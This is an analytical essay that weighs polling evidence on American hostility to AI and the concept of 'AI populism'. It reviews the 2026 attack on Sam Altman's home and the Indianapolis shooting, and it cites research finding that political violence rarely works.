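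One exception is that between the two Annenberg surveys, the share who had used AI almost every day in the past month fell from 22 to 16 percent, and the share who had not used it at all rose from 16 to 21 percent. The drop in near-daily use was largest among adults under 30, so the summer break from classes may explain some of it.

Estimates of daily use also vary between pollsters. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau 2026), a report for the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that a majority said they used AI at least once a day, about twice the share in the Pew and Rutgers surveys. Some people count the AI summaries in a search engine and others count only chatbots, so a small change in the question could change the estimate substantially.

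Widespread use of AI is weaker evidence of approval than it seems. Some employers require their staff to use AI, and many companies have built it into products that people already had. Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor of the Rutgers report, says that people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". Usefulness and convenience are reasons to like AI, but someone who uses it only because it is expected may not approve of it.

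In the Annenberg survey, heavy users of AI were much less hostile to it than non-users, but they were not favorable on balance. Among heavy users, 29 percent expected AI to have a positive impact on the country and 29 percent expected a negative one. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 9 percent expected a positive impact and 54 percent a negative one.

People who use AI more tend to like it more, but this pattern doesn't hold across age groups. In the Pew report that Landymore describes, adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots (66 percent) and also the most likely to expect AI to harm society (48 percent). Something other than unfamiliarity must be bothering young adults, and their growing pessimism about jobs is an obvious candidate.

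Few Americans want AI to make important decisions. In a Rutgers University survey about decisions such as who gets a job, a loan or parole, fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI decide alone, and about half (45 to 54 percent, depending on the decision) did not want it involved at all.

### Slowing AI or stopping it

The public also favors a milder policy than hatred would suggest. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 poll in which Americans wanted to slow the development of AI but not stop it. They held this view even though pessimism outweighed optimism and most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

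A probability survey later that month supports the first half of this finding. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27 percent thought the pace was about right. Majorities of both parties said "too fast", though the share was larger among Democrats (76 percent) than Republicans (54 percent).

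The AP-NORC question does not distinguish people who want AI to develop more slowly from people who want it gone. But about half of respondents said promoting technological innovation should be a highly important part of the government's approach to AI, which is hard to reconcile with wanting the technology gone. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be highly important, and a similar share said this about protecting workers.

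### How much the issue matters to voters

Salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. A person can dislike AI and still vote based entirely on grocery prices.

AI is a low but rising priority for the American public. In September 2026, 16 percent of Americans named AI as a policy priority in Navigator's polling, more than double the share in December 2025. Boudreau notes that AI remained far behind the cost of living and jobs. Jain describes an early summer poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted for the magazine The Argument, in which 6 percent put AI among their top two issues.

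In that second poll, 27 percent of voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, yet nearly all of them left AI out of their top two issues. Jain concludes in the headline that they "don't care". They might also think that extinction is far off or that no politician can prevent it, or they might have agreed with an alarming statement without much thought. Each of these would be a reason to take the 27 percent less literally.

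AI looks far more pressing when a poll asks about it alone. Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 40 percent of voters in a Fox News poll from May called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37 percent called it very urgent. Respondents can call any number of issues urgent, but when they have to rank AI against rent and health care, most put it lower.

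### The technology, the companies and their leaders

Like the polls Barnes cites, all five surveys in Roser's comparison asked about the technology, not the companies, so opinion of the companies could be better or worse.

The closest recent figures are about trust. In 2026, 27 percent of Americans told Gallup that they trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025 but above the 2023 and 2024 levels. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30 to 20 percent, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent. However, the question covers any business that uses AI, such as a bank or a supermarket chain. Pew's 2024 question about American companies is closer to a question about the AI industry itself, and Pew also found that most people had little or no confidence in those companies.

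In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent of respondents backed independent safety standards for AI companies. That support is a sign of suspicion, but people also support safety standards for airlines and drug companies, whose products they value.

Americans also have little faith in the politicians who would regulate AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 31 percent approved of how Trump was dealing with AI. Twenty-three percent said the Democrats would handle it better, 21 percent said the Republicans would, and 39 percent trusted neither party. Distrust of AI companies may therefore partly reflect a general distrust of powerful institutions, and the polls do not show how much of it is due to the companies' own conduct.

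None of the survey results above measures opinion of Altman, Amodei or any other AI executive by name, so the claim that the public hates the industry's leaders is still a guess. Opinion of AI is not a safe substitute, because many people who use ChatGPT may not know who runs OpenAI.

### Other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries about their concern and excitement over AI, and the United States stood out for its skepticism (Jungco, 2025, *Americans Lead the World in AI Anxiety, Pew Study Shows*). Concern was lower in many of the other 24 countries (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*).

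The gap with China is especially large. In a 2024 Ipsos survey included in Stanford's 2025 AI Index, 83 percent of respondents in China thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, so the real gap may be smaller.

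## What is AI populism, and does it describe the public?

The journalist Jasmine Sun defines AI populism as the view that AI is a political project of the elite that people should resist. The definition fits the campaigners Sun met in Washington better than it fits the general public. Most Americans doubt that everyone will gain from AI, but many expect benefits from it, and about two-thirds think they should get a share of the money it makes.

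### Sun's definition

Sun lives in San Francisco and writes about the beliefs and habits of people who work in AI. She published the essay *AI populism's warning shots* in her newsletter, jasmi.news, on April 14, 2026, less than two weeks before Barnes's article appeared. She had visited Washington in February and again in March, and sat in closed meetings where rival political groups described their upcoming AI campaigns. She told subscribers that the essay was one of the newsier posts she writes quickly, so her definition of AI populism is closer to a working description than a finished theory.

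Sun attributes these beliefs to AI populists:

- AI is more than a normal technology. It is also a political project that serves an elite.
- The people who make it are billionaires out of touch with ordinary life.
- They are pushing it onto a public that does not want it.
- Their aims are sinister. Sun's examples are layoffs and surveillance.
- AI's usefulness is beside the point. ChatGPT may be handy and Waymo's driverless taxis may be a little safer than human drivers, but AI populists oppose the technology anyway because of what it would do to society.

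A person can hold some of these beliefs without the others. Someone who expects AI to destroy jobs may blame competition between companies rather than a plan to get rid of workers. Someone who resents the chatbot in their search engine may have no opinion about billionaires. Polls that measure one belief at a time can't show how many people hold all of them.

### What Barnes changed

Barnes quotes most of the definition in The New Republic but ends the quotation at "unwilling public", just before Sun describes the sinister aims, and doesn't indicate that Sun's sentence continues. The cut makes AI populism sound milder. It keeps the belief that billionaires are imposing AI on everyone but removes the belief that they are doing it in order to fire people and watch them. More Americans would probably agree with the shortened version.

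Barnes also leaves out Sun's next sentence, about usefulness, and this omission matters more to the argument. Barnes writes that people might accept the downsides of AI in return for a clear benefit. Sun's AI populists would not, because they don't judge AI by its usefulness. So either the angry people in the article are not AI populists in Sun's sense, or better products would not win them over.

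The biggest change is in what the definition applies to. Sun defines a worldview, but Barnes uses her definition for the whole "populist backlash", which means applying a theory about billionaires to a teenager who told Gallup that AI makes them angry. By the last paragraph, Barnes is writing about an "AI populism movement".

Sun is partly responsible for this, because she also uses the term loosely. In the essay, she lists opposition to data centers, artists' hunts for colleagues who use AI, and assassination attempts as expressions of AI populism, although she admits she does not know what motivated Altman's attackers. In Bankless' *AI Populism* (2026), an interview for a podcast mostly about cryptocurrency, she described a growing "mass movement".

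### Why Sun thinks it is growing

Sun's explanation starts with powerlessness. Most people know nobody who works at an AI company or on AI policy, and they never get to vote on what the companies build, so they use whatever leverage they have, such as blocking a data center. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice, Sun said that data center protests and booing at graduation ceremonies may not be the smartest ways to make AI safer, but that people feel they have no other options.

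Sun thinks young people are especially angry because their prospects already looked poor. In her account, Gen Z grew up believing that gambling and dubious cryptocurrencies were the only ways to get ahead, and is now told that AI is the reason it can't find work. *A Seat on the Rocket Ship* cites a finding by the education company Cengage that 30 percent of last year's graduates found full-time work, down from 41 percent the year before. That drop could explain graduates' pessimism, but the finding does not show that AI caused it. Sun's emphasis on the young fits the polls, which show opinion worsening most clearly among adults under 30.

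Sun takes a more general explanation from *The Technology Trap*, a history of automation by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey. Frey distinguishes enabling technologies, which let people do something new, from replacing technologies, which take over work that people already do. The telescope was an enabling technology because it let astronomers see the moons of Jupiter and put few people out of work. The power loom was a replacing technology because it took over the work of hand-loom weavers. Frey argues that people's attitudes to a technology depend on what it does to their incomes, so they are more likely to resist the replacing kind.

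AI can be either, depending on the worker. Sun told Bankless that demand for senior software engineers was strong, while new graduates struggled to find jobs because they were not much better than the AI. She guessed that only 5 or 10 percent of American jobs were very easy to automate, and disagreed with Dario Amodei's more drastic forecasts. But she thinks even a small number of layoffs could cause a large backlash, because people who lose a career in middle age rarely retrain. She gives the example of American factory workers, many of whom did not move away or learn to code when their plants automated.

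If Frey is right, the people whose incomes AI threatens should be the most hostile to it. The growing concern among young adults fits this prediction, because they compete for entry-level jobs. But the share of people who expect AI to do more harm than good is much larger than the share of workers who fear for their own jobs. Many people must therefore dislike AI for reasons other than their own income, even if some worry about their children's.

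### The campaigners in Washington

Sun also thinks interest groups are attaching their old agendas to AI. She compares this to how Washington used competition with China to justify almost anything over the previous decade. Senator Bernie Sanders can cite AI as a reason for government health insurance or a tax on billionaires, and the Pentagon can cite it as a reason to control private companies. AI is well suited to this because nobody knows exactly where it is heading.

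Sun identified the AI populists more clearly in the 80,000 Hours interview, naming labor unions, social conservatives who worry about AI companions replacing human relationships, environmentalists, and defenders of states' rights. She thinks they differ from AI safety researchers because they worry less about the technology's own properties than about it giving a few rich people one more way to gain power over everyone else.

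This makes the term much more precise, but it describes lobbyists and activists like those Sun had met, not the general public, whom she had not surveyed. These groups exist to promote a worldview, whereas most voters can be annoyed about an electricity bill without having one.

Rebecca Lissner of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy research organization, had talked to a wider range of people. In late 2025 she gathered more than 300 Americans from 29 states to discuss the country's role in the world, and found that they wanted to talk about AI. Lissner (2026) reports in *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America* that many of them recognized that AI strengthens the American economy and military, but they were more worried about jobs, inequality, children's education, misinformation, and the hum of data centers. Lissner did not choose them at random, and she focused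 on swing states, but their complaints were mostly practical. Her essay, published two months before Sun's, also forecast a populist backlash, but she seems to have meant a popular backlash against the tech industry, without the rest of Sun's definition.

### The grand bargain

Sun doubts that the industry can simply push ahead. She proposes a "grand bargain", a major government plan that would address the public's main fears about AI and redistribute a meaningful part of the gains. She admits in a footnote that she does not know what the plan would contain.

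By the Bankless interview in May, she had some possible policies in mind, including longer unemployment insurance, higher taxes on corporations and capital gains, and a shorter working week. Her model was the 20th-century American factory, where owners who brought in machines had to negotiate with strong unions that could tie wages to productivity. She thinks this may be why mechanization did not set off a Luddite-style revolt. Most of the office workers whose jobs are threatened by AI have no union.

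Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Sun for 80,000 Hours, asked how material benefits could win over people who don't care whether AI is useful. Sun replied that medical advances alone might not be enough, because the distrust comes from inequality, and that people would need to see a clear economic benefit. She half-joked about a big gold check from Trump and OpenAI arriving in the mail. Her answer weakens the claim that AI populists don't care whether AI is useful, since cash benefits would apparently change their minds.

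But when a Bankless host suggested to Sun that the anger about wealth is really about power, she called this a good diagnosis. She said people dislike the idea of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because it would leave them dependent on whoever holds the money. If she is right, payments would help only when combined with some control, such as shares or a vote.

### An older anger

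Brian Merchant, a tech journalist who wrote a sympathetic history of the Luddites, thinks AI populism is just populism, not a new worldview. In *AI as the new avatar of American capitalism*, Merchant (2026) argues that people see AI as an extension of an economy that was already unfair. He wrote it after students booed a commencement speaker for praising AI. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*, a podcast by Bateman and Merchant (2026), he describes automation as a centuries-old struggle in which bosses use new machines to weaken workers. *Imagining an Alternative to AI-Supercharged Capitalism* quotes a similar, earlier view from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, that most fears about AI "are best understood as fears about capitalism".

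Precariat Musings' *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* (2026), a newsletter post that quotes both Sun and Merchant, gives a longer history. It blames the elites of the English-speaking countries, who it says shared wealth fairly widely after the Second World War but kept most of the gains for themselves from about 1980. After decades of stagnant wages, rising house prices and weaker unions, it argues, people don't believe those elites' promises to share the benefits of AI.

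Sun would accept much of this. Her essay describes existing anti-elite attitudes turning into anger at AI billionaires, and she told 80,000 Hours that the populist backlash existed before AI became its target. The disagreement is over whether AI has added anything to that backlash.

The timing suggests that it has. Concern about AI jumped in the months after ChatGPT came out, and a resentment that had been building since 1980 can't explain such a sudden change on its own. That resentment also did not always extend to technology. In 2015, 35 years into the period that Precariat Musings blames, 71 percent of Americans told Pew that tech companies had a positive effect on the country and 17 percent a negative one, according to Krugman's *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*.

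Some fears are also specific to AI. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said of the university's September poll that Americans were concerned about future AI threatening humans but much more worried about people using AI to harm others. People who fear scams that use cloned voices don't necessarily object to capitalism. The older anger may better explain why so many people expected the worst from AI than why they started to worry when they did.

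Precariat Musings also points to China, where it says people are more cheerful about AI because they trust their leaders to keep raising living standards. Sun, who spent two weeks there asking about this, agreed that decades of rising incomes mattered, but she also found resignation. Protest is dangerous, and people fear that if they refuse to use AI, someone who does use it will replace them. High approval of AI in Chinese polls may therefore partly reflect a belief that there is no alternative.

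Willison (2026), a programmer's weblog, quotes an AI executive, apparently Amodei, who also blames distrust, calling the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes that go back decades. He has an interest in this explanation because critics accuse him of frightening the public.

### Krugman's five causes

Paul Krugman, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, rejects the idea that people always dislike new technology. Besides the 2015 poll, he cites a 1999 survey in which Americans were very positive about computers and technology, especially if they used the internet. He gives five reasons why AI is different, and says that they reinforce one another:

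- The companies themselves warned that AI would do terrible things.
- Employers and tech companies force people to use it, for instance by putting AI into Google's search results.
- Data centers are a visible reminder of its costs.
- Tech companies had lost the public's trust by 2022, through the harm done by social media and the declining quality of their products.
- People associate AI with the very rich men who promote it, and expect it to make them richer.

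Only the points about forced use and rich promoters closely match Sun's definition. Krugman's explanation allows for people disliking AI for different reasons, which fits the polls better than a single worldview does. A retiree who wants the old Google back and a graduate who can't find a job can both dislike AI without agreeing about anything else.

The list is weak because almost any evidence would be consistent with it. Krugman does not rank the causes or cite a survey that asks people why they dislike AI. The loss of trust in tech companies also came before the jump in concern about AI, so it may have made people receptive to bad news without causing the jump itself.

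### AI safety and the populists

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, described these politics before Sun did, and she credits him as one of the first to take them seriously. Shakeel Hashim's Transformer essay *AI populism's safety problem* quotes Leicht's warning that environmental and labor groups have bigger lobbies and constituencies than people worried about catastrophe. Leicht expects the safety advocates to lose out when the two sides want different things. Hashim was using the phrase "AI populism" in early April, before Sun's essay.

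Hashim thinks existential risk is a "very junior partner" in the anti-AI coalition. When Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt data center construction, Sanders talked at length about human extinction, but Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. Hashim also quotes a Sanders adviser who accused traditional AI safety groups of being too cozy with AI development. He still thinks joining the populists may be the only way for safety advocates to be heard, since he sees little chance of passing strong technical rules on their own.

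Sun told 80,000 Hours that the safety community was divided over this, with some groups building alliances and others fearing that the public would focus on lesser issues. She gave the example of data centers' water use, which she considers a serious misuse of lawmakers' time.

The alliance was still intact in September. *The rise of AI populism* (2026), a newspaper column in the Mining Journal, describes a Washington conference where Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both attacked the "corporate oligarchs" behind AI and demanded a stop to it, citing the threat to jobs and to the human species. Merchant also softened toward the safety argument that month. In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (2026), Merchant denies that AI will exterminate humanity but thinks the idea may help the movement against big tech. However, Hashim worried mainly about what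 would happen once Ocasio-Cortez replaced Sanders as leader of the populist left, which a conference headlined by Sanders can't show.

### Who do people think will gain?

If AI populism were common, most people would expect AI to enrich the elite at everyone else's expense. The polls that come closest to measuring this suggest that many people do expect something like it.

Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports on an Economist/YouGov poll from May in which 64 percent thought it unlikely that AI would create economic gains that benefit everyone. Only 8 percent thought it very likely. But even an enthusiast might doubt that any technology could benefit everyone. YouGov also uses an opt-in panel.

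Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works with Democrats, found the same percentage on a broader question. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports that 64 percent of the firm's respondents thought things in America are "rigged for the elite". This result supports Merchant's view, since the question was about the country, not AI. Blue Rose Research (2026) also surveyed 6,265 people through online panels in December 2025 and found that 61 percent thought their lives had become less affordable over the past year. AI came 29th in the firm's ranking of 39 issues, though it had risen faster than any other. Sun argues that the low rank understates AI's importance, because politicians can connect it to the issues at the top of the list, such as the cost of living and corruption.

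People seem to expect AI to make money for someone. Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that studies what the public wants from companies, found that the share of Americans expecting AI to help economic growth rose from 47 percent in fall 2025 to 59 percent in summer 2026. Its chief executive, Martin Whittaker, concluded that people still "need convincing" that they will benefit. Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports on a separate survey. Wanting a share is a populist demand in the ordinary sense, but an odd one for people who want to resist the whole project. That demand suggests that Sun's grand bargain would be more popular than her AI populists' outright opposition.

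Workers are more pessimistic about how AI will affect them. In June, Ipsos surveyed a probability sample of 1,533 people in or close to the workforce for the Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive group that campaigns on economic policy. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) reports that respondents expected AI to eliminate jobs and put more pressure on workers.

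Some people make the complaint in almost the same terms as Sun. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* quotes a Democratic woman aged 35 to 49 who expects AI to cause mass layoffs and make the wealthy wealthier "while the bottom half sinks lower". Comments like this show that some people outside Washington hold the view, but not how common it is, because the pollster chose which comments to quote.

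### How many people fit the definition?

A Fox News poll of voters comes closest to covering Sun's two examples of sinister aims. Voters thought AI does more to hurt than to help privacy, by 63 percent to 13, and job creation, by 56 to 21. On people's daily lives, the negative side led by only 5 points. Voters therefore share the worries about surveillance and layoffs, but Fox News asked only about AI's effects, so the poll doesn't show whether they think anyone intends those harms.

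The claim that AI's usefulness is beside the point describes the public least well. CBS News found that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI, even as they worried about jobs. Heavy users are much less hostile to AI than non-users, probably in part because they find it useful. Sun herself told Bankless that most people like asking chatbots for medical advice, and said a New York bill that would restrict this was stupid.

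Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that the term "AI" has no coherent meaning, and that protesting against AI as if it were a single thing helps the companies. Someone who wants AI to search for new drugs but not to screen job applicants is neither for nor against AI as a whole, and Sun's definition doesn't account for them.

No published poll appears to have tested Sun's full definition of AI populism. About one in five people give the most hostile answer available in polls. Anyone who sees AI as a sinister project would presumably choose that answer, but many of those who choose it must be hostile for other reasons. The share of the public that meets the full definition is therefore probably well under a fifth.

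Better questions could separate the competing explanations:

| Explanation | Question to ask | Answer that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI populism (Sun) | Would you still oppose AI if it were useful to you? | Yes, because of who controls it |
| Older anti-elite anger (Merchant, Precariat Musings) | Do you trust AI companies less than banks or drug companies? | No, about the same |
| Several separate causes (Krugman) | What is your main reason for disliking AI? | Many different reasons, none dominant |
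| Threatened incomes (Frey) | Could AI take over your own work? | People who say yes are much more hostile |

A pollster would need to ask the same people all four questions. It would also help to know whether people who think the country is rigged for the elite dislike AI more than those who don't. If they dislike it no more than others do, that would weaken both Sun's and Merchant's arguments. An experiment could also test the grand bargain by telling a random half of respondents that every American would own a share of the AI companies, then asking all respondents whether they want AI development to slow down.

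## What is known about the attacks, and is the article right about violence?

The two attacks that open Barnes's article happened, and both appear to have been about AI, though the attackers seem to have had different grievances. Research mostly supports Barnes's claim that political violence does not work, but it covers revolutions, terrorist groups and riots better than lone attackers. Much less evidence supports the forecast of more violence.

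### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors have charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a Houston suburb, with throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home on April 10, 2026. He has pleaded not guilty. The New Republic states as fact that he carried out the attack, although he had not yet entered a plea when the article came out.

Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* gives the federal prosecutors' account. They say Moreno-Gama traveled from Texas to kill Altman and threw the firebomb at about 3:30 a.m., which started a fire at the top of a driveway gate. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, tried to break in with a chair, and threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside. Police arrested him there. Cameras recorded both incidents, and no one was injured.

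He faces two prosecutions. The possible sentences below come from Courthouse News and an Associated Press report by Rodriguez (2026), *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home was in midst*.

| | Main charges | Possible sentence |
|---|---|---|
| California | Two counts of attempted murder, attempted arson, and lesser charges (eight in all) | 19 years to life |
| Federal | Attempted damage and destruction of property by means of explosives | 5 to 20 years |
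| Federal | Possession of an unregistered firearm | Up to 10 years |

(Federal law classes a firebomb as a firearm, so the last charge does not have to involve a gun.)

The attempted murder counts concern Altman and a security guard at the house. Under California law, prosecutors must prove that Moreno-Gama intended to kill, so a trial would probably depend more on his state of mind than on the video.

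The US attorney in San Francisco, Craig Missakian, said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism. Federal law defines domestic terrorism but does not make it a separate crime. Neither federal charge is for attempted murder, but *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) describes an alleged plan to kill the head of a major AI company.

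The main evidence of motive is a document that police say they found on him. According to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), it was titled "Your Last Warning" and advocated killing Altman and other AI executives and investors. Rodriguez reports that he warned in his writings of "impending extinction". Authorities say he wrote that he had to "lead by example" if he was going to advocate for others to kill. Barnes reports that he called himself a "butlerian jihadist" on Instagram, a reference to a war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels.

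Diamond Ward, the deputy public defender representing him in the state case, called it a "property crime, at best" and accused prosecutors of exploiting a vulnerable young man's illness to win a billionaire's support. She said he is autistic and was in an acute mental health crisis. His parents said they had been trying to get him treatment and that he had never been arrested. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, answered that she would bring the same charges no matter who the victim was. She also said in April that there was no evidence of mental illness.

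Newsday reported that Moreno-Gama entered his plea to the state charges on May 5. In June, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were searching for a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout, and were considering whether she had helped him. The call is very weak evidence of a conspiracy, since she could easily have been a friend who knew nothing of any plan.

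On July 8, a judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, at which a judge decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. The defense's account had become more specific by then. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that Ward said her client had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment. The court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant gets treatment and a judge can eventually dismiss the charges. Ward said the defense was not pursuing diversion for the time being, although Maxwell had reported in June that it was.

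The two sides' accounts of his mental state are partly compatible. Someone experiencing psychosis can still plan a trip and write down reasons for it, and those reasons may come from ideas that many healthy people hold. But if Ward is right about the psychosis, the attack is poor evidence of what healthy people with the same ideas are likely to do.

It is also poor evidence of populism. The fear in the alleged writings is that AI will wipe out humanity, which someone could believe without resenting billionaires.

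### The shooting in Indianapolis

The shooting at Ron Gibson's home happened four days before the attack on Altman's, not three as Barnes writes. WFYI's *Targeted shooting at home of Indy city-county councilor includes anti-data center message* (2026) reports Gibson's account that someone fired 13 rounds at his front door shortly before 1 a.m. on April 6 and left a note reading "No Data Centers". The gunfire woke Gibson and his eight-year-old son, but neither was hurt, according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*.

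The data center was further along than Barnes's phrase "potential data center project" suggests. A city commission had approved its construction on April 1, five days before the shooting, according to Good Morning America (2026). The company behind it is Metrobloks, and the site is in Martindale-Brightwood, a historic neighborhood partly in Gibson's district. Mirror Indy (2026) reported that Gibson had publicly supported the project despite opposition from his constituents.

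Indianapolis police led the investigation with help from the FBI. They had made no arrests when Barnes wrote in late April, so the note was the only public evidence of a motive. It points clearly to the data center, but it doesn't show whether the gunman cared about AI. People also object to data centers because of noise, water use and electricity bills, and would do so whatever the computers were used for.

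The Indianapolis shooting is unlikely to have inspired Moreno-Gama's attack, although the two came close together. According to hotel records that Maxwell describes, Moreno-Gama checked in to a San Francisco hotel on April 6, the day of the shooting. Unless he left Texas within hours of hearing about it, he had already planned the trip.

### The shots near Altman's home two days later

Barnes leaves out a second incident at Altman's home, which Sun's essay treats as another attack. The omission was probably right.

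Early on April 12, someone in a passing car appears to have fired a gun near the house. Police traced the car, arrested a 25-year-old woman and a 23-year-old man, and seized three firearms from a home. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) mentions neither Altman nor AI. Officers booked both suspects for negligent discharge (firing a gun recklessly), not for shooting at an inhabited home, which is a more serious offense in California.

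OpenAI told Fox News (2026) the next day that the incident was unrelated to Altman and that nothing indicated anyone had targeted his home. The company had no obvious reason to play down a real attack on its chief executive. The police said their investigation was still open, so a link could have emerged later, but the public evidence showed none.

Early coverage made the connection look stronger than it was. The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack* (2026) called the gunfire the second security incident at the property in three days. That is accurate, but many readers would infer that two groups had tried to hurt Altman.

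### Who condemned the attacks, and who cheered

Organizations that campaign against the AI companies quickly condemned the attack on Altman's home. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, said on the day of the attack that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI".

Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's forum on the chat platform Discord about two years before the attack. PauseAI said he had no role in the group and had posted about 34 messages in that time. It said none contained an explicit call to violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous". Discord banned him after the attack for behavior outside the platform.

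In Indianapolis, too, community groups and local leaders from across the political spectrum condemned the shooting, despite widespread local opposition to data centers, according to WHMI.

Altman responded to the firebombing with a blog post in which he called for less heated language about AI and said he welcomed valid criticism. Others blamed "AI doomers", people who believe that AI threatens humanity's survival. Nolan thought this explanation was too narrow because people had also turned against AI over jobs, the environment and its use in war.

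Barnes was more struck by the people on Instagram who celebrated. Their comments were real, and a company's security staff would be right to worry about them, but they are poor evidence of public opinion because people with strong feelings are much more likely to comment. If a million people see a post about the firebombing and 1,000 of them cheer, the comments will look overwhelmingly supportive of the attack, even though 99.9 percent of the audience wrote nothing of the kind. Some of the commenters may also be joking or live outside the United States.

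A minority of users writes most of the posts on other platforms too. In *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* (2021), Pew found that the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter wrote 97 percent of the tweets by American adults.

Still, the comments may reflect the views of more than a fringe. In December 2024, a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, and many social media users celebrated that as well. In an Emerson College poll soon afterward, 68 percent of voters called the killer's actions unacceptable and 17 percent called them acceptable, but among voters under 30, 41 percent called them acceptable. The sample of young voters was small, and calling a killing acceptable in a survey is very different from helping with one.

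### Is violence ever an answer?

Barnes writes that violence is "never an answer", a moral claim that no survey or experiment can settle. Taken literally, it is too strong for most people, who wouldn't condemn the armed resistance to the Nazis or someone who fought back against a murderer. Barnes presumably means violence against people in a democracy over a disputed technology, and almost everyone, including the industry's harshest critics, agrees that such violence is wrong.

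This view is hardest to defend to someone who sincerely believes that AI is about to kill everyone. They might argue that, if they were right, killing an executive would be self-defense on behalf of eight billion people.

But the argument fails even if the danger is real. OpenAI would replace a dead chief executive, and its rivals would keep building similar systems, so the killing would probably not remove the threat. It would also make it harder for others to slow AI down through laws and treaties. People who were certain of a coming catastrophe have often been wrong, which is a strong reason for a rule against killing that makes no exception for certainty.

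### Does political violence work?

Researchers can test Barnes's second claim, that violence is not "a politically effective tactic". The best-known evidence comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent.

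Chenoweth and Stephan think the main reason is that more people join nonviolent campaigns. An office worker or a grandmother can march or strike but is unlikely to join a guerrilla army. A large, varied crowd is also harder to repress, because soldiers and officials may have friends or relatives in it and refuse to act against them.

These figures fit the AI dispute only loosely. The campaigns aimed to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or break away from a state, while opponents of AI mostly want new laws or a veto over a local building. The comparison may also overstate the advantage of nonviolence, since people are more likely to take up arms where peaceful protest looks hopeless. Chenoweth and Stephan adjusted for differences such as the type of government, but could not adjust for everything. The violent campaigns also succeeded about a quarter of the time.

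Success rates have since fallen for both kinds of campaign. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, compared with 8 percent of violent ones.

Research on terrorism is closer to the April attacks because it deals with small groups. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Max Abrahms, another political scientist, studied 28 groups that the US government listed as terrorist organizations and found that they had achieved their policy goals only 7 percent of the time. Groups that mainly attacked civilians did worst. Abrahms argues that when a group attacks civilians, people conclude that it wants to destroy their society, whatever its stated goals, and so refuse to make concessions. Many of these groups had very ambitious goals, though, and might have failed with any tactics.

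Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) is more useful for the United States, because it measures how Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 affected American voters. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent. Violence by protesters had the opposite effect, moving news coverage and public concern away from civil rights and toward crime and disorder.

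To test whether the violence caused this change, Wasow used rainfall. Riots broke out in many cities after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. in April 1968, but fewer where it rained. Rain in April should not affect how people vote in November, except by preventing riots. So if dry places moved further toward the Republicans than rainy ones, the riots were probably the reason. Wasow estimated that the riots shifted white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percent and likely decided the close 1968 election.

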